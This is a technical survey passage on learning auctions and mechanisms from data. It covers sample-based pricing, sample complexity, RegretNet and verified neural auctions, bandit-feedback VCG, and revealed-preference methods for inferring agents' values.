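Suppose a seller knows that one past buyer was willing to pay s, and posts s as the price for a new buyer from the same population. If values are uniform on [0, 1], the new buyer accepts with probability 1 − s, so the seller expects to earn s(1 − s). Averaged over s, this is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A seller who knew the distribution would post a price of 1/2 and expect to earn 1/4, so pricing from a single sample earns two thirds of the optimal expected revenue.

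The same rule earns at least half the optimum for any regular distribution, meaning one whose virtual value never falls as the value rises. *Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) traces this guarantee to a theorem by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, which implies that a second-price auction with two such bidders earns at least as much as the best price for one. Each bidder in that auction faces the other's value as a price, just as a buyer under this rule faces a sampled value, and each contributes half the revenue on average. With uniform values the auction earns 1/3, so the sampled price earns 1/6.

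The guarantee cannot be higher than one half. Suppose a buyer accepts a price p with probability 1/(p + 1). Revenue is then p/(p + 1), which approaches 1 as the price rises, while posting the sample earns only 1/2 on average. In this example, discounting the sample would earn even less and adding 10% would earn more, but the higher price would sell nothing to a population whose values all lie within 10% of each other. Huang and colleagues prove that no other deterministic rule guarantees more than one half across all regular distributions.

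Sellers can get a stronger guarantee by ruling out such heavy tails. A distribution has a monotone hazard rate (MHR) if f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises, as with uniform and exponential distributions. For MHR distributions, charging a fixed fraction of the sample guarantees 0.589 of the optimum, and no deterministic rule can guarantee more than about 0.68. The best possible guarantee is still unknown, and *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) gives only a range for it. The paper gives a separate range for mechanisms that also exploit what the buyer knows about the distribution. For example, the seller can set the price at a multiple of the sample and have the buyer decide before seeing it. The buyer then accepts only if its value exceeds that multiple of the distribution's average, so the price the buyer expects to pay depends on an average that the seller never learned.

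A seller can also compare its revenue with the buyer's full value, which it could collect only if it knew every buyer's valuation. *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* (2026) proves that, for distributions between MHR and regular, the best deterministic rule by this standard is to post the sample itself as the price. The guarantee falls from nearly a quarter of the full value at the MHR end to nearly nothing at the regular end.

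Without any restriction on the distribution of values, no fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution. In an example from Cole and Roughgarden, a buyer's value is M² with probability 1/M and zero otherwise. If M is 1,000, one buyer in a thousand would pay €1 million, and the best price earns €1,000 per buyer on average. Yet about 90% of the time, 100 samples will all be zero and give no indication of what to charge. *Beyond Regularity* (2024) extends the guarantee of one half to a wider class of distributions, which it calls quasi-regular, but confirms that no guarantee is possible for arbitrary distributions. The benchmark for its guarantee is a second-price auction with the best single reserve price.

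A single sampled valuation, s, also helps sellers who otherwise see only whether buyers accept a price, because it tells them roughly where to search. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) proves that a seller who faces a regular distribution and wants at least 90% of the optimal revenue can be 95% sure that a suitable price lies between s/80 and 400s. This range is wide, but the seller would have no range to search without the sample.

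### How many samples are enough?

Cole and Roughgarden asked how many samples a seller needs to come within a share ε of the optimal revenue when several bidders compete for one item and their values come from different distributions. The natural method, running Myerson's auction as if the samples were the true distributions, can go badly wrong because a few high samples can make a high price look too profitable. If 99 of 100 sampled values are €1 and one is €200, a price of €200 appears to earn €2 per buyer, twice as much as a price of €1, but that estimate depends on a single sample. Cole and Roughgarden therefore discard the highest samples. They prove that the number of samples needed is polynomial in both 1/ε and the number of bidders.

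The dependence on the number of bidders is surprising because it disappears in easier versions of the problem. If all bidders share one distribution, the required number of samples depends only on ε, and if a quarter of the optimal revenue is enough, the seller needs only one sample per bidder. The difficulty comes from bids higher than any in the data. The virtual value of such a bid equals the bid itself if it is the top of the bidder's range, but may be much lower if higher values are possible. The seller cannot tell which case applies, and these bids account for much of the revenue.

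Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, found how fast the number of samples must grow. Their method lowers each estimated probability of a sale by a margin of error, then runs Myerson's auction on the lowered estimates. In the example above, the margin for the €200 price is about as large as the estimate of 1%, so that price no longer looks profitable, while the estimate for €1 hardly changes. Lowering the estimates is safe because an auction designed for a pessimistic distribution earns at least as much when bidders' values turn out to be higher. The table gives the number of samples needed from each of n bidders, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

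| Bidders' values | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Regular | n/ε³ |
| Monotone hazard rate | n/ε² |
| Between 1 and H | nH/ε² |
| Between 0 and 1, with ε as an absolute loss | n/ε² |

Cutting the loss from 10% to 5% therefore takes about eight times as much data for regular distributions and four times as much for MHR ones. No method can do substantially better, since the lower bounds grow at the same rates.

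With a single buyer and an MHR distribution, Huang and colleagues show that about 1/ε^1.5 samples are enough to find a nearly optimal price, fewer than the 1/ε² needed to estimate the revenue from one fixed price. A seller can find such a price without knowing what it will earn because the estimates for neighbouring prices tend to be wrong in the same direction. A sample of buyers with unusually low valuations lowers all of these estimates but barely changes which price has the highest one.

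All these results assume that the samples reflect bidders' true valuations. Second-price auctions can provide such samples, because truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy even if the reserve price is badly chosen. Truthful bidding is no longer dominant if bidders expect to return and want to keep future reserve prices low.

### RegretNet

With several items for sale, the seller usually has no formula to apply to the samples. The problem also needs far more data. Guo, Huang and Zhang cite one proof that learning a nearly optimal auction can take exponentially many samples, and another that polynomially many are enough if each bidder values a set of items at the sum of their separate values and the auction need only be approximately truthful.

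Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, accept approximate truthfulness and let a computer search for the auction. Their system, RegretNet, consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. Both take the bids as input. The allocation network outputs the probability zᵢⱼ that bidder i receives item j, and leaves some probability that the item stays unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction p̃ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of its expected allocation:

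pᵢ = p̃ᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ

where bᵢⱼ is the bid for item j. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than its allocation is worth to it on average.

If the designer trained these networks to maximise revenue alone, they would charge all bidders their full bids. For one item and one bidder with a value uniform on [0, 1], revenue would appear to be 0.5, twice the true optimum. A real bidder would then report a value just above zero and take the item for almost nothing. To prevent this, the designer measures each bidder's regret, the most it could gain by misreporting while the others' bids stay fixed, averaged over the sampled valuations:

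rgtᵢ = E[maxᵥ′ uᵢ(v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is the bidder's utility given its true value vᵢ, v′ is a possible false bid, and v₋ᵢ are the other bidders' values. If regret is zero for every bidder, bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy. In the example, regret averages 0.5.

The designer then maximises revenue subject to zero regret with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a growing penalty. Training minimises

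−revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ rgtᵢ)²

where λᵢ and ρ set the size of the penalty. In each step, the computer takes 128 sampled sets of valuations and searches for profitable lies by adjusting each bidder's report 25 times in the direction that raises its utility. It then changes the network parameters to reduce the whole expression. Every 100 steps it raises λᵢ by ρ times the remaining regret, so lies that still pay become more and more costly to the objective. Early in training the networks mostly gain revenue, and later they mostly lose regret.

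Dütting and colleagues trained their networks on 640,000 sets of valuations and tested them on 10,000 new ones. They drew both from a distribution they specified, so the experiments test how well the method searches for an auction rather than how well it learns from scarce market data. The table compares the results with known optima for one bidder and two items. RegretNet's average regret was below 0.001 in every case. The last column gives the results for RochetNet, a second design from the same paper.

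| Bidder's values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet | RochetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, both uniform on [0, 1] | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Additive, uniform on [4, 16] and [4, 7] | 9.781 | 9.734 | 9.779 |
| Additive, uniform over pairs summing to at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.388 |
| Wants one item only, both uniform on [0, 1] | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Wants one item only, both uniform on [2, 3] | 2.137 | 2.137 | 2.136 |

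RegretNet's revenue exceeds the optimum in two rows. This is possible because the optimum is the highest revenue of any truthful auction, and RegretNet's auctions are not quite truthful. The seller would earn 0.554 if the bidder reported honestly despite having a small incentive to lie. The true regret may be higher than measured, because the search can miss the most profitable lie.

RochetNet, which is designed for a single bidder, supports this explanation. It learns a menu of allocations and prices, and the auction picks the option that is best for the bidder according to the reported values. The bidder can't get a better option by lying, so regret is exactly zero, and the surplus revenue disappears.

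RegretNet's main advantage is that it also works when the optimal auction is unknown. For two bidders and two items, with all values uniform on [0, 1], it earned revenue of 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier computational method. Dütting and colleagues think it highly unlikely that regret explains the difference. RegretNet's gains over simple auctions vary. With one bidder and ten items, it earned 3.461, compared with 2.495 from selling each item separately and 3.457 from selling all ten as a bundle.

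### Making learned auctions exactly truthful

One solution is to search only among auctions that are truthful whatever their parameters. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, use a generalisation of VCG for this. An affine maximiser auction gives each bidder i a weight wᵢ and each possible allocation k a boost βₖ, and then chooses the allocation with the highest

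Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(k) + βₖ

Each bidder pays the amount by which its participation reduces the rest of this sum, divided by its own weight. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in VCG.

The earlier Myerson auction example, with bidder A's value uniform on [0, 1] and B's on [0, 2], fits this form. Let both weights be 1, and let the boosts be 0.5 for selling to A, 0 for selling to B and 1 for keeping the item. If A's value is 0.7 and B's is 1.1, the totals are 1.2 for selling to A, 1.1 for selling to B and 1 for keeping the item. A wins and pays 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, as under Myerson's rule.

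Curry and colleagues learn the weights and boosts from sampled valuations, along with lotteries that give bidders items with some probability. The trained auction can be easy to inspect. For example, one had 2,048 lotteries available but used only ten. However, with several bidders and items, the best truthful auction may not be an affine maximiser, in which case training cannot find it.

Another solution is to train a more flexible network and check it afterwards. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) does this for a single item when bidders' values are correlated. Giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value may then fail, because raising a bid also changes the estimate of what the rival would pay, so a bidder could lose by bidding more. An auction of this kind is truthful only if a winner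 still wins after bidding more, in which case the winner pays by the same rule as in Myerson's auction.

One method trains a small network to imitate the revenue-maximising allocation. That allocation often violates, in minor ways, the condition that a winner must not lose by bidding more, but a small network tends to smooth over these violations. An exact optimisation program then searches all possible bids for any that remain. If it finds none, this proves that the auction is truthful. If it finds one, the designer can add a penalty for that case and train the network again. As a last resort, the auction raises the winner's price above every bid at which the winner would have lost, and cancels the sale if the winner's bid is below that price.

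In tests on 17 two-bidder distributions, the verified auctions earned on average 0.26% less than an upper bound that may be out of reach for any truthful auction. A second-price auction with the best reserve price fell 4.2% short, and a version of RegretNet that the researchers made exactly truthful fell 2.7% short. With five bidders, that version fell 2.8% short and the second-price auction fell 2.4% short. Guo, Liu and Conitzer conclude that violations of truthfulness inflate the original RegretNet's revenue. Their comparison doesn't show by how much, because verification also required a much smaller allocation network, which may have reduced revenue. Their method requires the joint distribution of values to calculate the allocation it imitates.

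### When agents don't know their own values

Bidders in all these auctions know what the item is worth to them, but a company that rents computing power may learn the value of faster service only after using it. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies a designer who has to learn such values over many rounds. In each round, the designer chooses an allocation and charges prices, and each agent then reports how much it gained. An agent's gains vary randomly around a fixed average. Only that agent sees them, so it can lie in every round, and it may accept early losses to influence later allocations.

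The designer must try allocations that look poor, both because they might be better than they seem and because the designer needs their results to calculate VCG payments, as with the losing advert in the earlier example. Kandasamy and colleagues measure the total loss relative to VCG separately for society, the agents and the seller. They prove that after T rounds, the largest of these losses must be of order T^(2/3) or more, even if everyone reports honestly, and their algorithm nearly achieves this rate. At that rate, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

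Truthfulness holds only in the long run. An agent may gain by lying, but its average gain per round tends to zero. The designer also has to choose between a stronger guarantee against lying, which comes from using separate rounds for exploration, and a stronger guarantee that honest agents won't lose money, which comes from favouring allocations that could still turn out to be best.

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a market whose state changes over time. The seller observes the current state, such as which items are available, but doesn't know how its allocations affect the next one. Bidders again report their gains after each round. The seller keeps each allocation policy for a while and charges nothing until the market has settled into its new pattern. The seller then charges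 prices, collects data and calculates a new policy, along with, for each bidder, the policy that would be best without that bidder.

The losses again grow at about T^(2/3) if the seller knows the number of rounds, T, in advance. The proof assumes that the market can move from any state to any other in a single round, and the guarantee against lying assumes that the other bidders' reporting strategies don't change over time. Leon and Etesami report no experiments, so it is unclear how quickly the method would work in a real market.

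### Replacing shared beliefs with data

A prior can also help a designer predict how agents will respond to a rule, because their response depends on their beliefs. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) consider a company that pays people to label images but never sees the correct labels. It can reward workers for agreeing with each other, but the right rewards depend on how each worker's observation changes their beliefs about what the others observed. If the company gets this wrong, workers may lie or guess, which spoils the data it needs to correct the mistake. The company therefore starts with rewards generous enough to keep honesty optimal under a wide range of beliefs, and lowers the rewards as its estimates improve. Over T tasks with N workers, the extra cost grows in proportion to N√T. The method assumes that workers care only about the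 current task and that their utility is the reward minus a known cost of effort.

The designer and an agent could also share a dataset instead of a prior. For example, a regulator and a drug company may have seen the same trial results but drawn different conclusions. The more complicated the regulator's approval policy, the harder it is to predict how the company will respond, so the regulator can protect itself by penalising complexity when choosing a policy.

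If the interaction repeats, the designer can make forecasts from past outcomes. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) assumes that the agent learns well enough for its average payoff to approach that of the best fixed response in hindsight. The designer makes calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and treats each forecast as if it were a common prior. Over time, the designer does nearly as well as with the best fixed policy. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) points out that this result also needs restrictive assumptions about how well the designer's and agent's interests align. An agent may be indifferent between two responses that have very different consequences for the designer, who cannot tell from a forecast which one the agent will choose.

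The table compares the main methods with the analytical mechanisms. All of them keep the assumption of quasi-linear utility, and all but the simplest posted prices rely on agents' reports.

| Method | What it drops | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and auctions from samples | A known prior | Honest samples and limits on the distribution |
| RegretNet | A formula for the best auction, and exact truthfulness | Many sampled valuations, and bidders who ignore small gains from lying |
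| Learned affine maximisers | A formula, and any guarantee of reaching the optimum | Many sampled valuations |
| Verified networks | Independence between bidders' values | The joint distribution of values |
| VCG from feedback | Agents' advance knowledge of their values, and exact truthfulness | Reported gains, many rounds and stable average values |
| Online dynamic VCG | The same, and a market that stays the same | Reported gains, an observable market state and many rounds |
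| Adaptive rewards for reports | Knowledge of agents' beliefs | A known cost of effort, and agents who don't plan ahead |

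## What does observed behaviour reveal about one agent's preferences?

Nearly all the learning methods above still ask agents something, even if only how much they gained. A designer who sees only actions can try to do three things for each agent: test whether its choices fit any utility function, recover that function, and predict what the agent would choose under new rules. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Many utility functions can fit the same choices, and the designer can sometimes predict an agent's choices well without knowing which function is right.

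Economists call the study of preferences through behaviour revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach in 1938 as a theory of the consumer based entirely on behaviour, and much of the theory still concerns a shopper with a budget. Computer scientists call the recovery of goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning.

### Testing whether any utility function fits

Suppose an agent buys 1 kg of rice and 2 kg of flour when rice costs €1 per kilo and flour costs €2. When the prices swap, it buys 2 kg of rice and 1 kg of flour.

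| Prices (rice, flour) | Cost of 1 kg rice, 2 kg flour | Cost of 2 kg rice, 1 kg flour | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1, €2 | €5 | €4 | 1 kg rice, 2 kg flour |
| €2, €1 | €4 | €5 | 2 kg rice, 1 kg flour |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other bundle for €1 less and spent the euro on a little more of both goods. Turning that down reveals that it strictly prefers the bundle it chose. The two purchases reveal opposite preferences, so no utility function that rises with both quantities fits them.

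The test needs some assumption of this kind, because an agent indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. It is enough to make the weaker assumption that for any bundle, the agent would prefer some slightly different one. Economists call this local non-satiation.

With more purchases, a contradiction can involve a longer chain of choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such contradictions. Suppose the agent bought bundle A when it could have afforded B, bought B when it could have afforded C, and so on down to Z. GARP then requires that A cost at least as much as Z when the agent bought Z. With only two goods, checking every pair of purchases is enough to test GARP.

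An agent that maximises a utility function of this kind always satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP fits some utility function, and a well-behaved one. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof. Write xᵗ for the bundle the agent bought on occasion t, and pᵗ for the prices. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uᵗ and λᵗ, with every λᵗ positive, such that for every pair of occasions s and t

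uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

Here uᵗ is the utility of bundle xᵗ, λᵗ is the utility of an extra euro on occasion t, and pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more bundle xˢ would have cost than xᵗ. The inequality means that the utility of xˢ can exceed that of xᵗ by at most the utility of the extra money. Since the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, a computer can quickly find a solution or prove that none exists.

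In the example, each alternative was €1 cheaper, so the inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − λ². Adding them gives λ¹ + λ² ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive.

Now swap the purchases, so that the agent buys more of whichever good is cheaper. Each bundle costs €4 and the alternative would have cost €5. The inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ + λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + λ², and one solution sets both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1. Afriat's method turns this solution into a utility function for every bundle, including those the agent never bought:

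U(x) = minₜ {uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)}

With r kilos of rice and f kilos of flour, this is the smaller of r + 2f − 4 and 2r + f − 4. Any bundle the agent could have afforded on the first occasion satisfies r + 2f ≤ 4, so its utility is at most 0, which is the utility of the bundle the agent bought. The same argument works for the second occasion.

GARP is a weak test when the analyst has few observations or has information about the goods that the test doesn't use. Suppose a ticket that pays €1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 40 cents, and one that pays €1 on tails costs 20 cents. An agent who buys one heads ticket passes the test, as anyone does with a single purchase. But the agent could have bought two tails tickets for the same money, which pay twice as much with the same probability. GARP does not rule out this choice because it treats money on heads and money on tails as unrelated goods.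 *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) surveys stricter tests for particular theories. For example, a risk-averse agent who maximises expected utility buys a larger payoff in one state than in another only if the first state is more likely or payoffs there are cheaper.

### How inconsistent is the agent?

Real purchases often violate GARP, and the usual measure of how far they do is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over alternatives that cost at most e times as much as the chosen bundle, and a strict preference only over those that cost less than that. The index is the highest e at which the revealed preferences contain no contradiction, or the upper limit of such values if there is no highest one.

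In the rice and flour example, the agent spent €5 each time and the alternative cost €4. If e is above 0.8, both alternatives cost less than 5e, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 they cost exactly 5e, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 4/5 = 0.8. A utility function can explain why the agent preferred its purchase to anything costing up to 80% as much, but not to everything within its budget. On one reading, the agent wasted up to a fifth of its money.

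*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can miss a violation altogether. Suppose an agent buys 1 kg of rice and 2 kg of flour when both goods cost €1 per kg. It spends €3, and 2 kg of rice and 1 kg of flour would have cost the same. When rice costs €2 per kg and flour still costs €1, the agent buys that second bundle for €5, although the first would have cost €4. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1.

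A rational agent can also violate GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy only whole units. With €3 to spend, the shopper buys one unit of the first good when the prices are €3 and €2, and one unit of the second when the prices are €2 and €3. The other good was cheaper both times, but the shopper could afford only one unit either way, so a shopper who just wants as many units as possible has no reason to prefer one good over the other. The violation disappears if the shopper can spend the spare euro on something divisible, because buying the more expensive good then means giving up some of it.

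### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that utilities are concave, which implies that a half-and-half mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Afriat's theorem implies that no finite set of purchases at fixed prices can contradict this assumption. If any non-satiated preferences fit the purchases, so does the utility function that Afriat's method constructs, which is concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions.

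If an agent dislikes mixtures of goods, its purchases don't reveal how much it dislikes them, because it never buys one. Suppose an agent gets utility r² + f² from r kg of one good and f kg of another, so that it prefers 2 kg of either good to 1 kg of each. Whenever the prices differ, it spends its whole budget on the cheaper good. An agent with the concave utility r + f does the same, so these purchases can't be used to tell the two agents apart.

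Agents in a mechanism rarely face fixed prices, however. What one agent can achieve may depend on what others do, or on a tax whose rate rises with income. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, extended the theorem to such constraints. They describe the options on occasion t by a function gᵗ that is negative inside the feasible set, zero on its boundary and positive outside. In Afriat's inequalities, gᵗ(xˢ) replaces the difference in cost:

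uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ gᵗ(xˢ)

GARP still characterises utility maximisation when "inside the boundary" replaces "strictly cheaper". Snow and Krishnamurthy extend inequalities of this kind to several agents at once to test for social optimality.

The function constructed from these inequalities may not be concave, and the data can now show that no concave function would fit. *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2014) illustrates this with a diagram. As a numerical example, suppose a farmer's land can yield any r kg of rice and f kg of flour with r² + f² ≤ 5. The farmer grows 1 kg of rice and 2 kg of flour one year, and 2 kg of rice and 1 kg of flour the next. Both options were available in both years, so the farmer must be indifferent between them. The farmer could also have grown slightly more than 1.5 kg of each, since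 1.5² + 1.5² is only 4.5. With a concave utility function, that would have been better than either choice, so the farmer's utility is not concave. The utility function r² + f² fits the choices in both years.

Forges and Minelli's test for concavity replaces each curved boundary with its tangent at the chosen point and then applies GARP. For the farmer, the tangents have the same slopes as the prices in the original rice and flour example, and the test fails in the same way.

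### What recovery leaves open

When the agent bought more of whichever good was cheaper, the analyst could have set u¹ to 0, both λs to 1, and u² to any number between −1 and 1. Depending on that number, the fitted utility function ranks the first bundle higher, the second higher, or the two equally. The purchases don't determine the ranking because the agent never bought either bundle when it could afford the other. More generally, according to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), all the utility functions that fit the purchases agree on how to rank two purchased bundles only if a chain of revealed preferences connects them.

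Observing more varied choices narrows the range of preferences an agent could have. Forges and Minelli prove that an analyst who could observe an agent's choices from every feasible set in a very broad class would learn the agent's complete ranking. The class includes sets that amount to a choice between just two bundles. The analyst must also see every option the agent would be willing to choose from each set. Otherwise, an agent that is indifferent between two bundles but always picks the same one would appear to prefer it.

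Even a complete ranking of outcomes does not show how much an agent prefers one to another, because if a utility function U fits the agent's choices, so does 2U or any other increasing transformation of U. A designer who wants to add up agents' utilities therefore needs a common unit, which usually means assuming quasi-linear utility and inferring values in money.

### Recovering values from first-price bids

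In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so every bidder bids less than its value. An analyst can infer these values from the bids by assuming that bidders are risk-neutral, draw their values independently from the same distribution, and play an equilibrium.

With n bidders, let G(b) be the probability that any one rival bids less than b, and g(b) the density of rivals' bids. The analyst can estimate both from past auctions. A bidder with value v who bids b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected gain is

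(v − b) G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Raising the bid slightly increases the chance of winning, but also the price. At the best bid the two effects cancel out:

(v − b)(n − 1) G(b)ⁿ⁻² g(b) = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Rearranging gives the value:

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b))

Suppose two bidders' bids are uniform on [0, 1/2]. Then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so v = b + b = 2b. A bidder who bids 0.30 has a value of 0.60, and values are uniform on [0, 1]. The analyst started without a prior and recovered one from the bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, credit Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong with studying this kind of estimation in 2000.

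The value inferred from a bid depends on what the bidders believed about their competition. If there were three bidders and the bids had the same distribution, the formula would give v = 1.5b, and a bid of 0.30 would imply a value of 0.45. Nekipelov and colleagues also object that bidders may not have reached an equilibrium, especially in markets that change daily, and that a complicated auction may have several equilibria that imply different values.

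Philip Haile and Elie Tamer showed in 2003 how to put lower and upper bounds on bidders' values without assuming equilibrium. They assume only that no bidder bids more than its value or lets a rival win at a price it would have been willing to beat. Nekipelov and colleagues object that the bounds are often very wide and don't carry over directly to repeated auctions.

### Inferring values from agents who are still learning

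Nekipelov and colleagues assume that advertisers have low regret instead of assuming equilibrium. An advertiser has low regret if it earns almost as much over time as it would have earned with the best fixed bid. Every agent in a Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so do agents who use any of several simple learning algorithms, even if they never settle on one bid.

Their application is sponsored search. The search engine ranks adverts by bid and a quality score, and an advertiser pays for each click the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The advertiser's value per click, v, is unknown but assumed constant. For any alternative fixed bid b′, the search engine can rerun its past auctions and calculate how many more clicks the advertiser would have received, ΔP(b′), and how much more it would have paid, ΔC(b′). If the advertiser's average regret is at most ε, then for every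 b′

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

A higher bid would have brought more clicks, so dividing by ΔP gives an upper bound on v. A lower bid would have brought fewer, so ΔP is negative and dividing by it gives a lower bound. Together, these bounds give an interval of possible values of v for each level of regret.

Suppose an advertiser received 10 clicks for €15 in a batch of auctions. A higher bid would have brought 4 more clicks for €12 more, and a lower bid would have lost 5 clicks and saved €10. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between 10/5 = €2 and 12/4 = €3 to it. If the analyst allows €2 of regret, the interval widens to between (10 − 2)/5 = €1.60 and (12 + 2)/4 = €3.50.

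The interval can also be empty. If the lower bid would have lost only 2 clicks and saved €8, a click would have to be worth at least €4 and at most €3, so no value is consistent with zero regret. Allowing more regret brings the two bounds closer together, and they meet at €3.33 when regret is €1.33. Nekipelov and colleagues get a single estimate in the same way, by choosing the value with the smallest regret, but they measure regret as a share of the best possible utility.

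They applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Bing. They picked accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, probably using software. In each account, almost zero regret was enough to explain about 30% of the listings, which are individual adverts with their own bids. Regret for the others was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Typical bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value. Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth, so the Bing data couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

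### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check the method because they had assigned the players' values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five to play advertisers for 25 minutes, with one auction per second. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. The players in each group competed for five ad positions with click rates from 2% to 38%, and could change their bids at any time.

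Half the groups played a VCG auction, and half played the generalised second-price auction that search engines commonly use. Within each half, some groups knew their values and others had to work them out from their earnings.

The players never reached an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often, even in the VCG auction with known values, where they could simply have bid their value throughout. Yet by the end, the allocation of positions achieved around 90–95% of the highest possible welfare. Regret also fell over time, as Nekipelov and colleagues' method requires.

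Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the game and compared the regret-based method with methods that assume equilibrium. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a percentage of the true value.

| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid, assuming truthful bidding | 23.4% |
| Generalised second-price | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
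| Generalised second-price | Best response to rivals' past bids | 28.9% |
| Generalised second-price | An equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% |

Only the gap between the regret-based method and the last method in the table was statistically significant. The last method assumes an equilibrium that matched only 13% of the auctions when Nisan and Noti did not adjust the bids. The regret-based method therefore did at least as well with a weaker assumption. However, an error of about a quarter is large for a designer who wants to set prices.

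The errors also varied with a player's value. Players with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with a value of 21 lost more than half. A player with the lowest value does best by accepting a poor position, and Nisan and Noti suggest that these players kept overbidding because they found losing frustrating. The values were assigned at random, so the cause must have been the players' situation in the game and not their character. Every method for the generalised second-price auction overestimated the values of the three lowest types, and the regret-based method put the lowest at 137% of its true value on average.

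Nisan and Noti got significantly better estimates by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. This method allows for players who try to reduce their regret but only partly succeed.

### Predicting choices under new prices

A search company that wants to change its auction needs to know how advertisers will respond, but may not need to know what a click is worth to them. The usual method is to run old bids through the new rules. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, point out that this ignores how advertisers would change their bids. Small experiments also miss these changes, because a company typically tests a new rule on at most 1% of auctions, and each advertiser sees too little difference to react.

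In one model, an agent repeatedly chooses among k options whose costs change every round. The analyst sees the costs and the choices but never the rewards. The analyst tracks every combination of average rewards that would make the agent's regret acceptably low, and predicts the option that is best under the largest share of these combinations.

Suppose a driver in steady traffic takes the highway when its toll is €3 and the back road when the toll is €6. If the driver always chooses well, the highway is worth between €3 and €6 more to them than the back road. At a toll of €5, the back road is the better choice for most values in that range, so the algorithm predicts the back road. If the driver takes the highway instead, the range shrinks to between €5 and €6. Every wrong prediction rules out part of the remaining range.

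Alaei and colleagues prove that someone who followed the predictions for T rounds would have regret of at most order k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T, where f(T) is a bound on the agent's own regret. They measure success by regret because exact prediction is sometimes impossible. If two options are equally good, the agent's choice between them is arbitrary. The algorithm also cannot anticipate the first time an agent takes an option that used to be too expensive. The proof also assumes that average rewards stay the same and that the agent knows the costs before choosing, which is only roughly true of advertisers. The model does not cover rule changes that alter what the options are worth, rather than only what they cost.

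### Does the agent want it, or is it a mistake?

Every method in this section infers preferences by assuming how the agent chooses. Afriat's test assumes that the analyst knows the budget and that tastes don't change between purchases. The formula for first-price bids assumes risk-neutral bidders in equilibrium, and the regret-based methods assume competent learners. If a method's assumptions are wrong, its estimates can be wrong even when they fit the data perfectly.

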